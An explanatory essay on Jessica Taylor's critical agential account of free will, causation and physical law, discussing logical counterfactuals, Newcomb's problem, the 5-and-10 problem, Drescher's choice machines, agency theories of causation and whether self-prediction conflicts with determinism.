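# Jessica Taylor's critical agential account of free will, causation and physics

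## The problem of choice in a deterministic world, and the answer that starts from physics

The critical agential account is a theory of free will, causation and physical law that Jessica Taylor, a researcher in decision theory, published as an essay in 2020. It is part of a long debate about how anyone can choose between actions if the laws of nature already determine what they will do. People usually start from the laws and ask what room they leave for choice, but Taylor starts from the ability to act and works towards the laws.

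In a later post, Taylor illustrated the difficulty with a robot that studies physics, learns that it is a machine and reads its own source code, which Taylor calls "A". The robot believes it is free to take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Afterwards it simulates "A" on the observations it had up to the moment of decision, and the output is X. But at the time it felt that it could have taken Y, and it wants to stay consistent with its earlier self. If it could have taken Y, then in some possible world with the same physical laws it does take Y, and in that world "A" returns Y on the same observations. No such world exists, because the output of "A" on a given input is mathematically fixed, like the product of two numbers.

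Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Runyan, in *Including or Excluding Free Will*, traces its influence to the success of Newtonian mechanics, which people took as evidence for it. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something, such as someone's action, had been different. People make such claims about things they know did not happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who has said that Bob never danced can add that if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced, but "if Bob danced, Leland danced" would sound wrong.

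Under determinism, even an ordinary counterfactual takes some care, because a different action requires a different past or a violation of the laws of physics. The robot needs a more problematic kind, a logical counterfactual, which is the supposition that a fixed program returns an output it does not in fact return. That is logically impossible, whatever the past or the laws of physics.

Philosophers disagree about whether suppositions of this sort are informative. Standard semantics makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and could not have been fish. It is therefore true that they would behave differently if they were fish, and also true that they would behave the same. By that standard, the robot may conclude both that it would have been better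 off if "A" had returned Y and that it would have been worse off. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, defend an alternative in which the supposition shifts the meaning of the logical words, so that the resulting claims are no longer trivially true. Taylor argues that nobody has given a good account of logical counterfactuals, and that in a sense nobody could, since reasoning about an incoherent world can go only so far before it reaches a contradiction.

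### Why it matters to people who design agents

Humans don't have access to their own source code, but a computer program may. Others may have the program's code too, and can copy it or run it in advance to see what it will do. Researchers use the term "embedded agency" for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) derive two requirements from it. Richness requires that the agent be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires that the theory leave out events the agent considers impossible. They argue that statistician Leonard Savage's classical framework has trouble meeting these requirements and that a later one, by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, meets them better. The robot violates austerity if it keeps thinking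 about Y after it has simulated "A".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took up the question because its researchers wanted to understand in advance how a very capable AI system would reason and decide. Such a system could inspect itself, so a theory that places the decision-maker outside the problem would be no use to it. A designer who programs a system to work out what would happen under each action, and then to take the best one, has to specify what it should compute for the actions that its own code rules out. Logical counterfactuals were one candidate for this computation. *Coherent Care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that decision problems are better defined from the standpoint of an agent's designer than from that of someone advising an agent that already exists.

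### Four theories and two boxes

A decision theory is a rule for ranking actions. The theories in this debate differ in what an agent holds fixed when it imagines another action, as Newcomb's problem shows. A Predictor who is very good at forecasting the agent's behaviour has prepared two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other, box A, holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor forecast that the agent would take box A alone, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. After the boxes have been filled, the agent chooses whether to take box A alone or both boxes.

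An agent that follows causal decision theory holds fixed everything its decision does not causally affect, including the contents of box A. Whatever box A contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking box A alone, so the agent takes both. If the Predictor is as accurate as described, the agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory holds fixed only its current beliefs about how things are correlated, and treats each action as evidence about what else is likely. Taking only box A is strong evidence that the box contains $1,000,000, so the agent takes only box A and expects to receive that amount.

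Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, developed timeless decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a computation, and holds fixed what it has already observed and whatever does not depend on that output. The Predictor made its forecast by working out the result of the same computation, so the forecast depends on the output, and the agent takes only box A.

In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed later, the agent imagines its decision function returning a different output both in itself and in the Predictor's model of it. It holds fixed only what does not depend on that function. This agent also takes box A alone. The theory differs from timeless decision theory only in problems where an agent does better by following a plan it would have made before it learned some fact.

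None of the four has won general agreement. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb's problem to support the causal theory and certain examples by Arif Ahmed to support the evidential one, and proposes a new account meant to get all the cases right. Functional decision theory has found little acceptance in academic philosophy. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors then rejected it. He published his report, along with his reasons for thinking the account wrong, in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

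The timeless and functional theories have the same problem as the robot, since each requires the agent to suppose that a definite computation returns something it does not return. Taylor raises this objection to the timeless theory in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, where she writes that "the ontology of logic does not natively contain the affordance of intervention". It is unclear what it would mean to change a result in arithmetic the way an experimenter can flip a switch in a circuit.

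### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent might try to rely on ordinary proof instead of impossible suppositions. This plan can fail even when the decision is very easy. For example, a $5 bill and a $10 bill are on a table, and the agent takes one and receives a reward of 5 or 10 accordingly.

Now suppose the agent has its own source code and a theorem prover. It looks for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take the $5, my reward is so much" and "if I take the $10, my reward is so much", and acts on the first such pair it finds. The "if" here is the material conditional, which counts as true whenever its first part is false. If the agent has somehow proved that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, disaster follows", which is true simply because it never takes the $10. Five dollars are better than a disaster, so the agent takes the $5, as it had proved it would.

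Even a sensible agent can arrive at that first proof, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. Let P be the pair "if I take the $5, I get 5; if I take the $10, I get 0". Suppose that P is provable and that the agent's search finds the proof before any competing one. Then the agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10. The agent can carry out this reasoning about its own code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5.

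The order of the search matters because an agent that first finds a sound proof that the $10 pays $10 will take the $10. An agent designed without this trap in mind isn't guaranteed to find that proof first. Researchers call the misleading conditionals spurious counterfactuals. Once the agent is certain to take the $5, "if I take the $10, I get a million" is logically just as true as the conditional that predicts disaster. But an agent that acted on the million would take the $10 and contradict that certainty, so only proofs that discourage taking the $10 can lead to the choice that keeps their conclusions true.

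The remedy goes by the name of "playing chicken with the universe". The designer adds a rule that comes before all others: if you have proved that you will not take some action, take it. A proof that the agent will leave the $10 on the table would now cause the agent to pick it up, so a consistent proof system cannot contain one. Nor can the agent prove that the $10 brings disaster. It can already prove that the $10 pays 10, and the two results together would amount to a proof that it never takes the $10. (Taylor noticed after writing up her own decision rule that it was open to the same problem and could borrow the same cure.)

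Playing chicken works by keeping the agent ignorant of what it is about to do, which may seem a perverse way to engineer one. It fits an old idea about free will, that several options seem open to people while they deliberate because they have not yet worked out which one they will take.

### Drescher's choice machine

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, developed that idea into a full defence of choice in a world of fixed physical facts. Taylor disagrees with him but calls his view particularly systematic and compelling. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher accepts a deterministic block universe, in which past, present and future all exist together as one unchanging whole, and next year's actions are part of it just as last year's are. He then describes a machine that could exist in such a universe. The machine has goals and a stock of assertions of the form "if the agent were to do X, then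 Y would probably occur", which it uses to select its actions.

An observer can ask why this machine took an action, which goal it was pursuing, whether it achieved that goal, and whether another action would have achieved it. The observer can also ask whether the assertion the machine relied on is true, and whether the machine would have acted differently, and done better, if it had included some further assertion. Insofar as these questions have answers, the observer can assess the machine's actions as means to its goals. Drescher proposes to call anything of this kind a choice machine, though he grants that all it will ever do is "inalterably determined once the system starts up".

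A chess program's code and its opponent's moves fix every move it makes. Still, we can correctly and informatively explain that it gave up a bishop to expose the enemy king, or that it lost because its search missed a reply by the knight. No explanation of this kind is true of a boulder rolling downhill. Determinism also gives the program no reason to stop calculating, because the calculation fixes the move, and without the search the program would make a different and probably worse one. The best thing about the physics-first view is that it requires no gap in physical law, explains why deliberation is worthwhile, and applies the same test to people and programs. By this test, Taylor's robot did choose X, and the discovery that "A" returns X only reveals how it chose.

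Taylor groups Drescher with Yudkowsky and with Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who argued for much of his career that free will and determinism are compatible. Yudkowsky's version has been influential on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. *Free Will*, the site's introduction to the topic, describes the question as "fully and completely dissolved" and refers readers to his posts, including one on how an algorithm feels from inside. A commenter on Taylor's decision-theory post put the idea in programming terms, saying that the algorithm includes subroutines that generate and evaluate possible worlds, and that these give it the perception of making choices.

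However, some of the observer's questions are themselves counterfactual. An observer who asks whether another action would have achieved the goal is asking about an action that occurs nowhere in the block universe and that the machine's code rules out, given what the machine observed. Drescher's test for choice therefore depends on counterfactuals, and anyone who adopts it needs an account of them that avoids the problem the robot ran into.

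### Taylor's reversal

Taylor studied computer science at Stanford, where she earned a master's degree, and was a research fellow at MIRI. Her interests include decision theory, naturalized agency (the study of agents as part of nature) and the foundations of mathematics. She later explained that she left MIRI partly because she disliked its security policies and thought it more important to discuss abstract research ideas, and partly because she expected advanced AI to take longer. Her essay appeared in 2020 on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work on AI alignment. She has since described it as a general framework that is "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places" and that led her to more specific results.

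Taylor uses "agent" to mean a perspective that receives observations, thinks and takes actions. She calls this an inside view and Drescher's an outside one, since he looks at a system and asks whether its actions connect with its goals. Her definition doesn't require goals. When a reader questioned the role of agency in the forum thread *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, she replied that she had not meant to require the optimization of a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). She also rejects, at least from the agent's perspective, Drescher's claim that the future is already determined.

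Taylor describes the rival theories as starting from physics, using it to explain the consequences of actions, and then explaining agency as the pursuit of good consequences. She reverses this order, taking agency as basic, explaining consequences by what an agent can do, and building physics on consequences.

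## Taylor's account, from actions to causes, laws and the agent's own computer

Taylor calls her account of what is real a critical agential ontology. "Critical" refers to the critical rationalism of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by making conjectures and trying to refute them. Everything Taylor's agent believes about the world is a conjecture, which the agent should give up if it proves incoherent or conflicts with observation. "Agential" means that the account takes an agent's point of view. Taylor was tempted to write "subjective" instead, but a subject may observe without being able to act.

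Taylor uses falsifiability mainly to say what claims mean, whereas Popper used it to separate scientific hypotheses from other claims. She calls a claim falsifiable if, supposing it is false, the agent can adopt some policy that will show it to be false. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history of observations. The agent may also believe in things it cannot test, but only tests give its beliefs a precise meaning.

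This ties meaning to a particular agent, which one forum commenter thought conflicted with Popper's philosophy. The commenter argued that a relativist can escape any contradiction by saying that a claim is true for one person and its denial true for another. Taylor replied that special relativity defines velocity relative to an observer and is still falsifiable. She granted that Popper stressed agreement between observers, but thought that Robinson Crusoe could in principle do science alone. Her reply is good enough for what follows, which involves only one agent, because a contradiction among that agent's beliefs still counts against them.

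Taylor assumes a kind of free will at the outset, since an agent is by definition able to act. She acknowledges this assumption and warns that it may cause problems later, but she does not try to prove that anyone is free. She wants to show that an agent who takes its freedom for granted can go on to believe in causes, physical laws and even a computer that it runs on, without obvious contradiction.

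### Actions and their consequences

Suppose the agent faces two buttons and believes "I will press the left button". It can refute this belief by pressing the right one. If it presses the left one, the belief turns out to be true, but it still isn't a law, because a law has to hold whatever the agent does.

The agent can also refute a proposed law stated as a formula. Let f be a computable function that returns an action, such as the rule "press left after an even number of presses and right after an odd number". The agent works out that f returns "left", then presses right, so "I will take action f()" isn't a law. Taylor concludes only that no computable function the agent knows can necessarily determine its action. Determinists can reply that the agent need not know the function. In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, a reader contrasted Taylor's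 kind of refutation with looking in a box to see whether it holds an apple or a pear, which does not change the fruit.

Claims about consequences are different. "If I take action A, I will immediately afterwards observe O" may be true or false, and the agent can't make it false just by being contrary. If it is false, the agent can find out by taking A.

The same goes for any finite set of such claims joined by "and". For example, if the claim "if I press left I will see red, and if I press right I will see green" is false, then at least one half is false, and pressing the button in that half will show this. The agent need not know beforehand which button that is, because the definition only requires that such a policy exist. If the agent gets only one press, it can't check both halves, but its belief about the other button still has a definite meaning. Taylor's robot needed such a belief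 about action Y, and here the agent can have one without a logical counterfactual.

### Causes

Taylor next considers events outside the agent, using the hypothesis that a match will light immediately if struck. An agent that can strike the match and see whether it lights can refute this hypothesis if it is false. An agent that cannot strike the match has no policy that would refute it, because although the agent might see somebody else strike the match, it cannot ensure that this happens. Taylor therefore defines causation in terms of the agent's abilities, so that the meaning of a causal claim depends on which interventions could refute it.

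She admits that this "seems somewhat wonky at first", but there is an independent reason to look for causes outside the equations of physics. In the doctoral dissertation *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) describes 26 billiard balls knocking into one another. Given the positions and velocities of all 26 at one time, Newton's laws yield their positions and velocities at another. When ball A hits ball B and B rolls off, the laws do not single out A's motion as the cause, and B's path also depends on the other 24 balls staying out of the way. But someone holding a cue can sensibly ask what B will do if they hit A harder.

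Taylor considers her definition quite similar to that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his influential causal models. In these models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | low), is higher than P(storm). If someone forces the needle down, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and P(storm | do(low)) equals P(storm), so the reading is not a cause of the storm. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) writes an agent's options in the same notation, as do(X = x), and has the agent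 choose the one with the highest expected utility.

The same conclusion about the barometer follows from Taylor's account, because her definition covers every policy open to the agent. "If the needle drops, a storm follows" may remain unfalsified as long as the agent only watches. But the agent could also push the needle down on a fine day, and no storm would follow.

Placebos are a harder case for Taylor's definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover better because of the placebo effect. Openly handing out the drug will never refute the claim "If patients take the drug, they do better." An agent who can slip the drug into the patients' food will discover the mistake, but an agent who can't may have no policy that reveals it, and Taylor's definition then seems to count the drug as a cause. James Woodward,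 a philosopher whose approach is close to Pearl's, rules this out by requiring that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable it changes.

For Pearl and Woodward, an intervention is a causal process of the right kind, and a natural event can qualify even if no person is involved. Taylor instead treats interventions as an agent's actions. She interprets Pearl through her own view, and notes that Drescher similarly observed that Pearl's formalism "models free will rather than mechanical choice".

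### Laws of nature

A law covers many cases. To show how an agent could test one, Taylor imagines a computer function that the agent can query from a terminal. The agent types a whole number, and the function returns "true" or "false". The hypothesis is that it returns "true" for every number. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many numbers. But if the hypothesis is wrong, the function returns "false" for some number, perhaps 4,096, and the agent can refute the hypothesis by typing 4, 0, 9 and 6.

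The test works only if the terminal is really connected to the function, an assumption Taylor calls a bridge condition. This condition makes the answers trustworthy and lets the agent identify which function the hypothesis is about, namely the one whose answers appear at this terminal.

Her physical example is constant gravity. The agent chooses a whole number as the height of an object. The object falls while a camera records its height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre, and afterwards the agent reads a printout. The bridge condition here is that the printout is a faithful record of this object's fall. Constant gravity is equivalent to a formula for the height h after t milliseconds, given the starting height h₀:

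h = h₀ − ½gt²

Near the ground, g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0098 millimetres per millisecond squared. Suppose the agent chooses 2,000 millimetres and air resistance is negligible. After 300 milliseconds the object should have fallen 0.0049 × 90,000 = 441 millimetres, so the printout should read 1,559. It should read 1,951 after 100 milliseconds and 775 after 500, and the object should reach the ground just before 639 milliseconds. If the printout reads 1,570 after 300 milliseconds, the law is false for this drop. The printout should stay at 2,000 for the first ten milliseconds, because the object falls less than half a millimetre in that time. The agent will not notice any irregularity too small to change a reading.

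The agent can therefore test the limited law that gravity is constant for every starting height in this set-up, to the camera's precision. If that law is false, the agent can refute it by choosing a height that produces a contradictory printout. Gravity is not constant everywhere, since objects on the Moon accelerate at about a sixth of the rate on Earth, but an agent with only this apparatus has no policy that would show this. Whether the limited law holds also depends on the range of heights the apparatus can reach. The Earth's gravity is about 3 percent weaker 100 kilometres up, so an agent who could drop things from there would refute a law that passes every test in an ordinary laboratory.

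Taylor concedes that all this is pedantic, but she thinks it is necessary because the next step is to apply physical law to the agent itself.

### The agent's own computer

Let C be a computer that takes its input from a sensor, such as a camera, and sends its output to an actuator, such as a motor. C works as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. C saves its whole history, which the agent can look up to test whether C follows a given set of rules, by checking whether each recorded state leads to the next as the rules require. The test is limited in the same way as the gravity test, since it covers only the states that C can reach.

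Next, the agent asks whether it is itself running on C. Taylor gives two conditions that would show it is not:

- There is a policy and a time t such that, if the agent adopts the policy, it observes O at time t and C observes something else.
- There is a policy and a time t such that, if the agent adopts the policy, it takes action A at time t and C takes some other action.

"I effectively run on C" is the hypothesis that neither condition holds. If so, C's observations and actions match the agent's own under every policy the agent may adopt. Video game players who don't know which figure on the screen is theirs do something similar when they move the joystick to see which one follows. A figure on a pre-recorded route might match their movements for a while by luck, but it wouldn't if they moved differently. Taylor says "effectively" because she does not claim that running on a computer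 consists only of matching observations and actions.

An agent may effectively run on several computers at once, because its actions can match those of more than one machine. Taylor considers this a natural way to handle identical physical copies of a single agent. It also means that "running on" a computer is different from being that computer, since one agent can't be two different computers.

In her follow-up essay on decisions, Taylor goes further and holds that the agent isn't identical with any computation either. If the robot were the program "A", it could not consider another action without a logical counterfactual. An agent that only runs on a computer can instead reason from "if I take Y, then C takes Y" to the consequences of C's taking Y. This avoids the problem, but it makes the agent something more than its hardware and program. A reader who thinks a mind is just a computation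 will want a separate argument for that.

Pearl raises a related difficulty in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He warns that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene. Taylor's agent can model its own hardware and still think of itself as the one who intervenes, because Taylor keeps the agent distinct from the hardware. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disputes Pearl's claim, arguing that one can imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws to work out what follows. If he is right, causation does not need an intervener outside the model, and Taylor has one less reason to keep the agent separate.

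### Agency theories and the charge of circularity

Taylor's definition of causation has a close predecessor, which she does not cite. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A is a cause of B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compared causation to colour. On one familiar view, to be red is to look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Menzies and Price argued that people understand causation through their experience as agents, much as they understand colour on this view through their experience as observers.

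Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, defends the theory against Woodward and restates a principle close to the first step of Taylor's argument: "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". People who believe they are deciding whether to press a button can't coherently believe they already know that they will press it. This principle concerns only what people can believe while deliberating. Taylor makes the stronger claim that no statement that they will press the button is a law, and she needs her assumption of freedom to reach it.

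Critics have long complained that agency theories of causation are circular. Striking a match already involves causing something, so defining causation in terms of striking matches seems to presuppose what it defines. Taylor's notion of falsifiability is open to the same complaint, because it depends on what a policy would reveal if the agent adopted it.

Menzies and Price answered that people learn from an early age what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any concept of a cause, much as a child learns "red" from samples of red things. Price now prefers to say that the theory explains why creatures like us talk about causes at all. This explanation requires that the creatures act, but not that they have a concept of action. Woodward accepts some circularity but denies that it does any harm. An experimenter can use her knowledge that she flipped a switch to find out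 whether the switch controls the light, without knowing the answer in advance.

Woodward's answer helps Taylor with the match example, since the agent only has to know that it can strike the match. The appeal to early experience also suits an account that starts from the agent's own point of view. But Price offers his answers to defend a theory about concepts. He grants that they would not satisfy someone who asks what the world must contain for there to be causation, and he thinks it would be just as bad to make agency a metaphysical primitive. Taylor does make agency a primitive, so she explains causes in the outside world by a power that she leaves unexplained. This is consistent with her aims, because she does not set out to reduce causation to something non-causal.

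Fernandes tries to avoid assuming an unexplained power. On her account, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. Fernandes defines Tamsin's freedom in terms of her beliefs. While Tamsin deliberates, her beliefs must not settle how she will decide, although her decision must settle what she will do. Fernandes criticises several rival accounts of this "epistemic freedom" for relying on a primitive ability to believe at will. Her account, like Taylor's, starts from deliberation and arrives at causation, but it makes a weaker assumption.

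### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but no one can move a continental plate. By the reasoning that Taylor applies to the match, no one could falsify the claim that friction between plates causes earthquakes. People can choose where to put their instruments, so they can test whether friction regularly precedes earthquakes. But this kind of test can't distinguish causation from correlation, which is what intervention was introduced to do.

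Menzies and Price discuss this example and reply by analogy. Seismologists can manipulate models of moving plates, and the real plates resemble those models in their intrinsic features. Woodward objects that small models often mislead, because processes that hardly matter at a small scale can matter at a large one. He adds that to know a model resembles the plates in the right respects, one must already know that the same causes operate in both. Price responds that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone assumes that causation works inside the sun much as it does here, and the agency theory can use whatever principles justify that assumption.

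Another reply is that if people could move the plates, doing so would bring about earthquakes. This is hard to apply to the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to form and so had no agents. Woodward relies on physical theory instead. It may be impossible to change the Moon's pull on the Earth without disturbing the tides in some other way, for instance because moving the Moon would take another massive body. But Newton's theory still determines how the tides would differ if only the Moon's pull were different, and Woodward thinks this is enough to make the Moon's pull a cause of the tides.

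Taylor does not discuss such cases. The reply from theory seems to fit her account best. On that reply, the agent tests laws in set-ups it controls, conjectures that they hold elsewhere, and works out what they imply for the plates. But Taylor shows that only the limited law is falsifiable, so the agent could hold the causal claim about the plates only as a conjecture it can't directly test. An agent strong enough to push the plates around could test it, so the claim's meaning would vary with the agent's strength. Price accepts a dependence of this general kind. He compares "cause" to "foreigner", which applies to different people on each side of a border, although foreigners are real. Most geologists would probably find such a dependence hard to accept for claims about what causes earthquakes.

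### Constructor theory

A reader pointed out that Taylor's approach resembles constructor theory, physicist David Deutsch's proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Freiberger (2020), in *Life, choice, other problems...and some answers*, introduces the theory in connection with things that physics can't quite explain, including life and free choice. Taylor has since called it the best-known way of reconciling physical causality with something like free will. Both accounts start from what can be done, whereas physicists more often start from an initial state and equations of motion. One commenter objected that some solutions to Einstein's equations, such as the Gödel universe and the Kerr black hole, contain closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. The commenter argued that no constructor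 could produce such a spacetime, so the theory would have to class it as impossible, even though physicists can find these solutions by solving the equations for all of spacetime at once. The commenter allowed that they might be missing something. The objection has less force against Taylor, whose definitions require only that one agent act first and observe afterwards.

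## Whether this freedom is consistent with determinism

By this stage, Taylor's agent believes both that it can press either button and that it effectively runs on C, a machine that follows fixed rules. These beliefs look hard to combine, and Taylor does not claim to have proved them consistent. She allows that there may be paradoxes and looks for them in four places.

### Simulating oneself

The agent refuted "I will take action f()" by computing f and then doing something else. It can't do the same with C, because its own thinking happens on C. C may run forever, so instead of waiting for a simulation of it to finish, the agent would have to pick a time t, simulate C for t steps, see what C does then and do the opposite. But simulating one step of C takes at least one step of C's own time, so by the time the simulation reaches step t, the real C has passed it and the agent has already taken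 the action it meant to defy.

This argument assumes that the only way to find out what C does at t is to go through all the steps. Many programs can be predicted without doing so. For example, anyone who reads the code of a program that counts to a million and then presses left can see what it will do. Taylor later came close to this problem in a post that models decisions in linear logic, where using a premise uses it up. The agent's code there is a program M, and the agent learns what M returns only by acting. She notes that the construction fails if M must answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run M for that many steps, learn its action and take the other one. The agent's reasoning does not count against M's time in that model, but it does in the original essay, so an agent with a deadline of 1,000 steps has no time to simulate all 1,000 and then respond. This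 difference matters a good deal because most real decisions have deadlines.

Even if time is counted in C's own steps, the agent could find a shortcut that reveals C's output before C finishes. Suppose C has 1,000 steps, and its program is to study its own code for up to 900 of them, ignore whatever it finds and press left. After 300 steps the agent reads the instruction to ignore its findings, so it knows that C will press left. If it effectively runs on C, it will press left too, and it can no longer refute "I will press left" at will. It has to give up either the freedom to refute such claims or the belief that it runs on C.

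A program that acts on what it finds does not have this problem. Suppose C looks for a proof of what it will do at t and, if it finds one, does the opposite, much like the agent that plays chicken with the universe. Then C cannot find a correct proof in time, because finding it would make the proof's conclusion false. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, makes a similar point against Seth Lloyd, who argued that people think they are free because they have no quicker way to predict a decision than to go through it. She replies that a quicker way would change nothing, since its result would become another input to the decision. Taylor's conclusion therefore holds for agents that respond to what they learn, but not because simulation is slow.

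### A prediction on the screen

Taylor next imagines a much faster computer that runs a copy of C and shows C the copy's action before C acts. Apparently, C can then do something else. But the computer's message is an observation, and C's action may depend on it. For the simulation to be accurate, the copy must see the same message, so the message has to be fixed before the computer can work out what C will do. Taylor stops there, saying that the attempted paradox would need further elaboration.

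With two actions, the elaboration is short. The fast computer can run the copy twice, once with "left" on the screen and once with "right". An agent that always responds to a given message in the same way must fit one of four descriptions:

| The agent | Sees "left" and presses | Sees "right" and presses | Truthful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | right | left | none |
| complies | left | right | both |
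| always presses left | left | left | "left" |
| always presses right | right | right | "right" |

The computer has no truthful message to show an agent that does the opposite of what the message says, and two it could show an agent that complies. The program that ignored its own findings belongs in the third row.

In the first row of the table, a computer that shows "left" can still correctly predict that the agent will press right, and its operators can seal that forecast in an envelope and open it afterwards. So the table limits what anyone can reveal to the agent, not what they can predict. Newcomb's Predictor, for example, does not show the agent its forecast. In a discussion under her post on decisions, Taylor said that free will and perfect predictors do not conflict as long as agents can't observe predictions of their own future actions. That condition is stricter than it needs to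 be, because an agent that does what the forecast says can read it without contradiction.

Ismael traces the puzzle to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven and notes that Popper had earlier made a similar point about prediction in classical physics. Her own example is a box with a green light and a red one. The box flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. A simple deterministic program can do this, so the ability to defy a prediction is not evidence against determinism. A forecaster who has to tell the box the prediction will fail, no matter how much time and computing power they have, because the announcement helps cause what the box does.

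Ismael also uses the second row, in which someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer is correct, so the oracle can give whichever one it prefers. Ismael thinks deciding is like this. People may fail to do what they decide to do, but they can't be wrong about what they are deciding, so they can decide without first checking the evidence about what they will decide. This addresses a gap in Taylor's case. Her tests show that an agent can't learn its action early enough to defy it, but the same is true of a falling rock. Ismael's comparison helps explain what a deciding agent has that the rock lacks.

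Taylor writes that if free will and determinism are compatible, this is due to limits on the agent's knowledge. A determinist can accept all of these limits, so they don't count against determinism itself. Carl Hoefer's article *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that nobody inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future, while parts of a world without determinism might be highly predictable.

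### Two causes for one effect

An older objection concerns downward causation. If a mental event such as a decision moves a physical object, then either the decision is itself physical or physics does not account for all the causes of physical events. In Taylor's set-up, the agent's action and C's output both switch on the same motor, so the motor seems to have one more cause than it needs.

Taylor defines causes by what the agent could test, so she asks how the agent could intervene on C's output. Suppose C is due to act at ten o'clock, and at nine the agent could build a circuit that will replace C's output with "left". If the agent builds it, the motor presses left at ten whatever the agent then chooses, and the cause is the decision made at nine. If the agent doesn't build it, the cause is its decision at ten. Only one of these can happen, so the two causes never conflict. But an agent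 that chooses "right" at ten while C's output is "left" no longer matches C, and Taylor has to say that it effectively runs on C with one exception.

This deals with conflict between the causes, but the traditional worry is that the decision is redundant. When nobody builds the circuit, C's earlier state and its program are enough to produce the output, so it is unclear what the decision adds. Taylor's definition of causation provides an answer, though she does not spell it out. The output is a cause if overwriting it would make a difference, and the decision is a cause if deciding otherwise would make a difference. These can both be true of the same event. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks only one thing can bring about an event, but that person is disagreeing with her definition.

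Like Taylor, other philosophers hope that a better account of agency or causation will remove the conflict between free will and determinism. *No Easy Compatibilism* discusses Ned Markosian, who argues that compatibilists can answer their opponents by treating agents as fundamental causes, and Scott Sehon, who argues that determinism concerns causes and so can't threaten free will if explanations of action are not causal. It describes such proposals as seeking "a simple escape" from determinism's threat. Taylor is closer to Markosian, since her agents also come first in the order of causes.

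### Whether physics can do without the agent

Taylor last considers the objection that the agent is unnecessary because physics can explain everything without it. She replies that the agent's observations are what need explaining, and that hypotheses explain them by making claims the agent could refute. Even people who want to eliminate minds from their theories believe in scientific observation. Science also includes running tests, so a scientific process both receives observations and takes actions, which makes it an agent in her sense. She argues that without agents, it is hard to say why anyone should believe physics or what it would mean for a physical hypothesis to be true.

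Readers challenged her on this in the comments on *Puzzles for Physicalists*, a follow-up post that lists questions she thinks physicalism answers badly. One reader said that automatic recording devices can do most of the observing in physics. Taylor answered that physicalists would still have to say what counts as a recording device. A rock bears marks of its past, but nobody builds theories from them until something else observes the rock.

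Another reader proposed a harder case, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In this case, intelligent creatures evolve on the grid, and they introspect, consider counterfactuals and make decisions. Someone watching from outside could understand all of this as mechanism. Some of the creatures might conclude that their experience requires fundamental free will, and the watcher could see that they were confused. The reader asked why we should think our own case is different.

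Taylor replied that the watcher starts with only the state of each cell and has to bring in concepts learned from being an agent to find creatures and decisions in the grid. She added that her own viewpoint is special to her only tautologically, that the creatures could say the same of theirs, and that a neutral map covering both should not treat either as special. This is a large concession, because such a map is roughly what the physicalist wants. If the map has no place for fundamental agency, the remaining dispute is whether people must start from their own viewpoint to draw it. Taylor makes a good case that they must, but this does not show that what they find once they have drawn it depends on a viewpoint.

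### What becomes of determinism

An early commenter on the essay gave the determinist's reply that the agent need not know the function f. It would be enough for the universe to compute f in real time, even if no other machine could. Taylor accepted the correction and changed the text to say that she had contradicted only one strong formulation of naive determinism.

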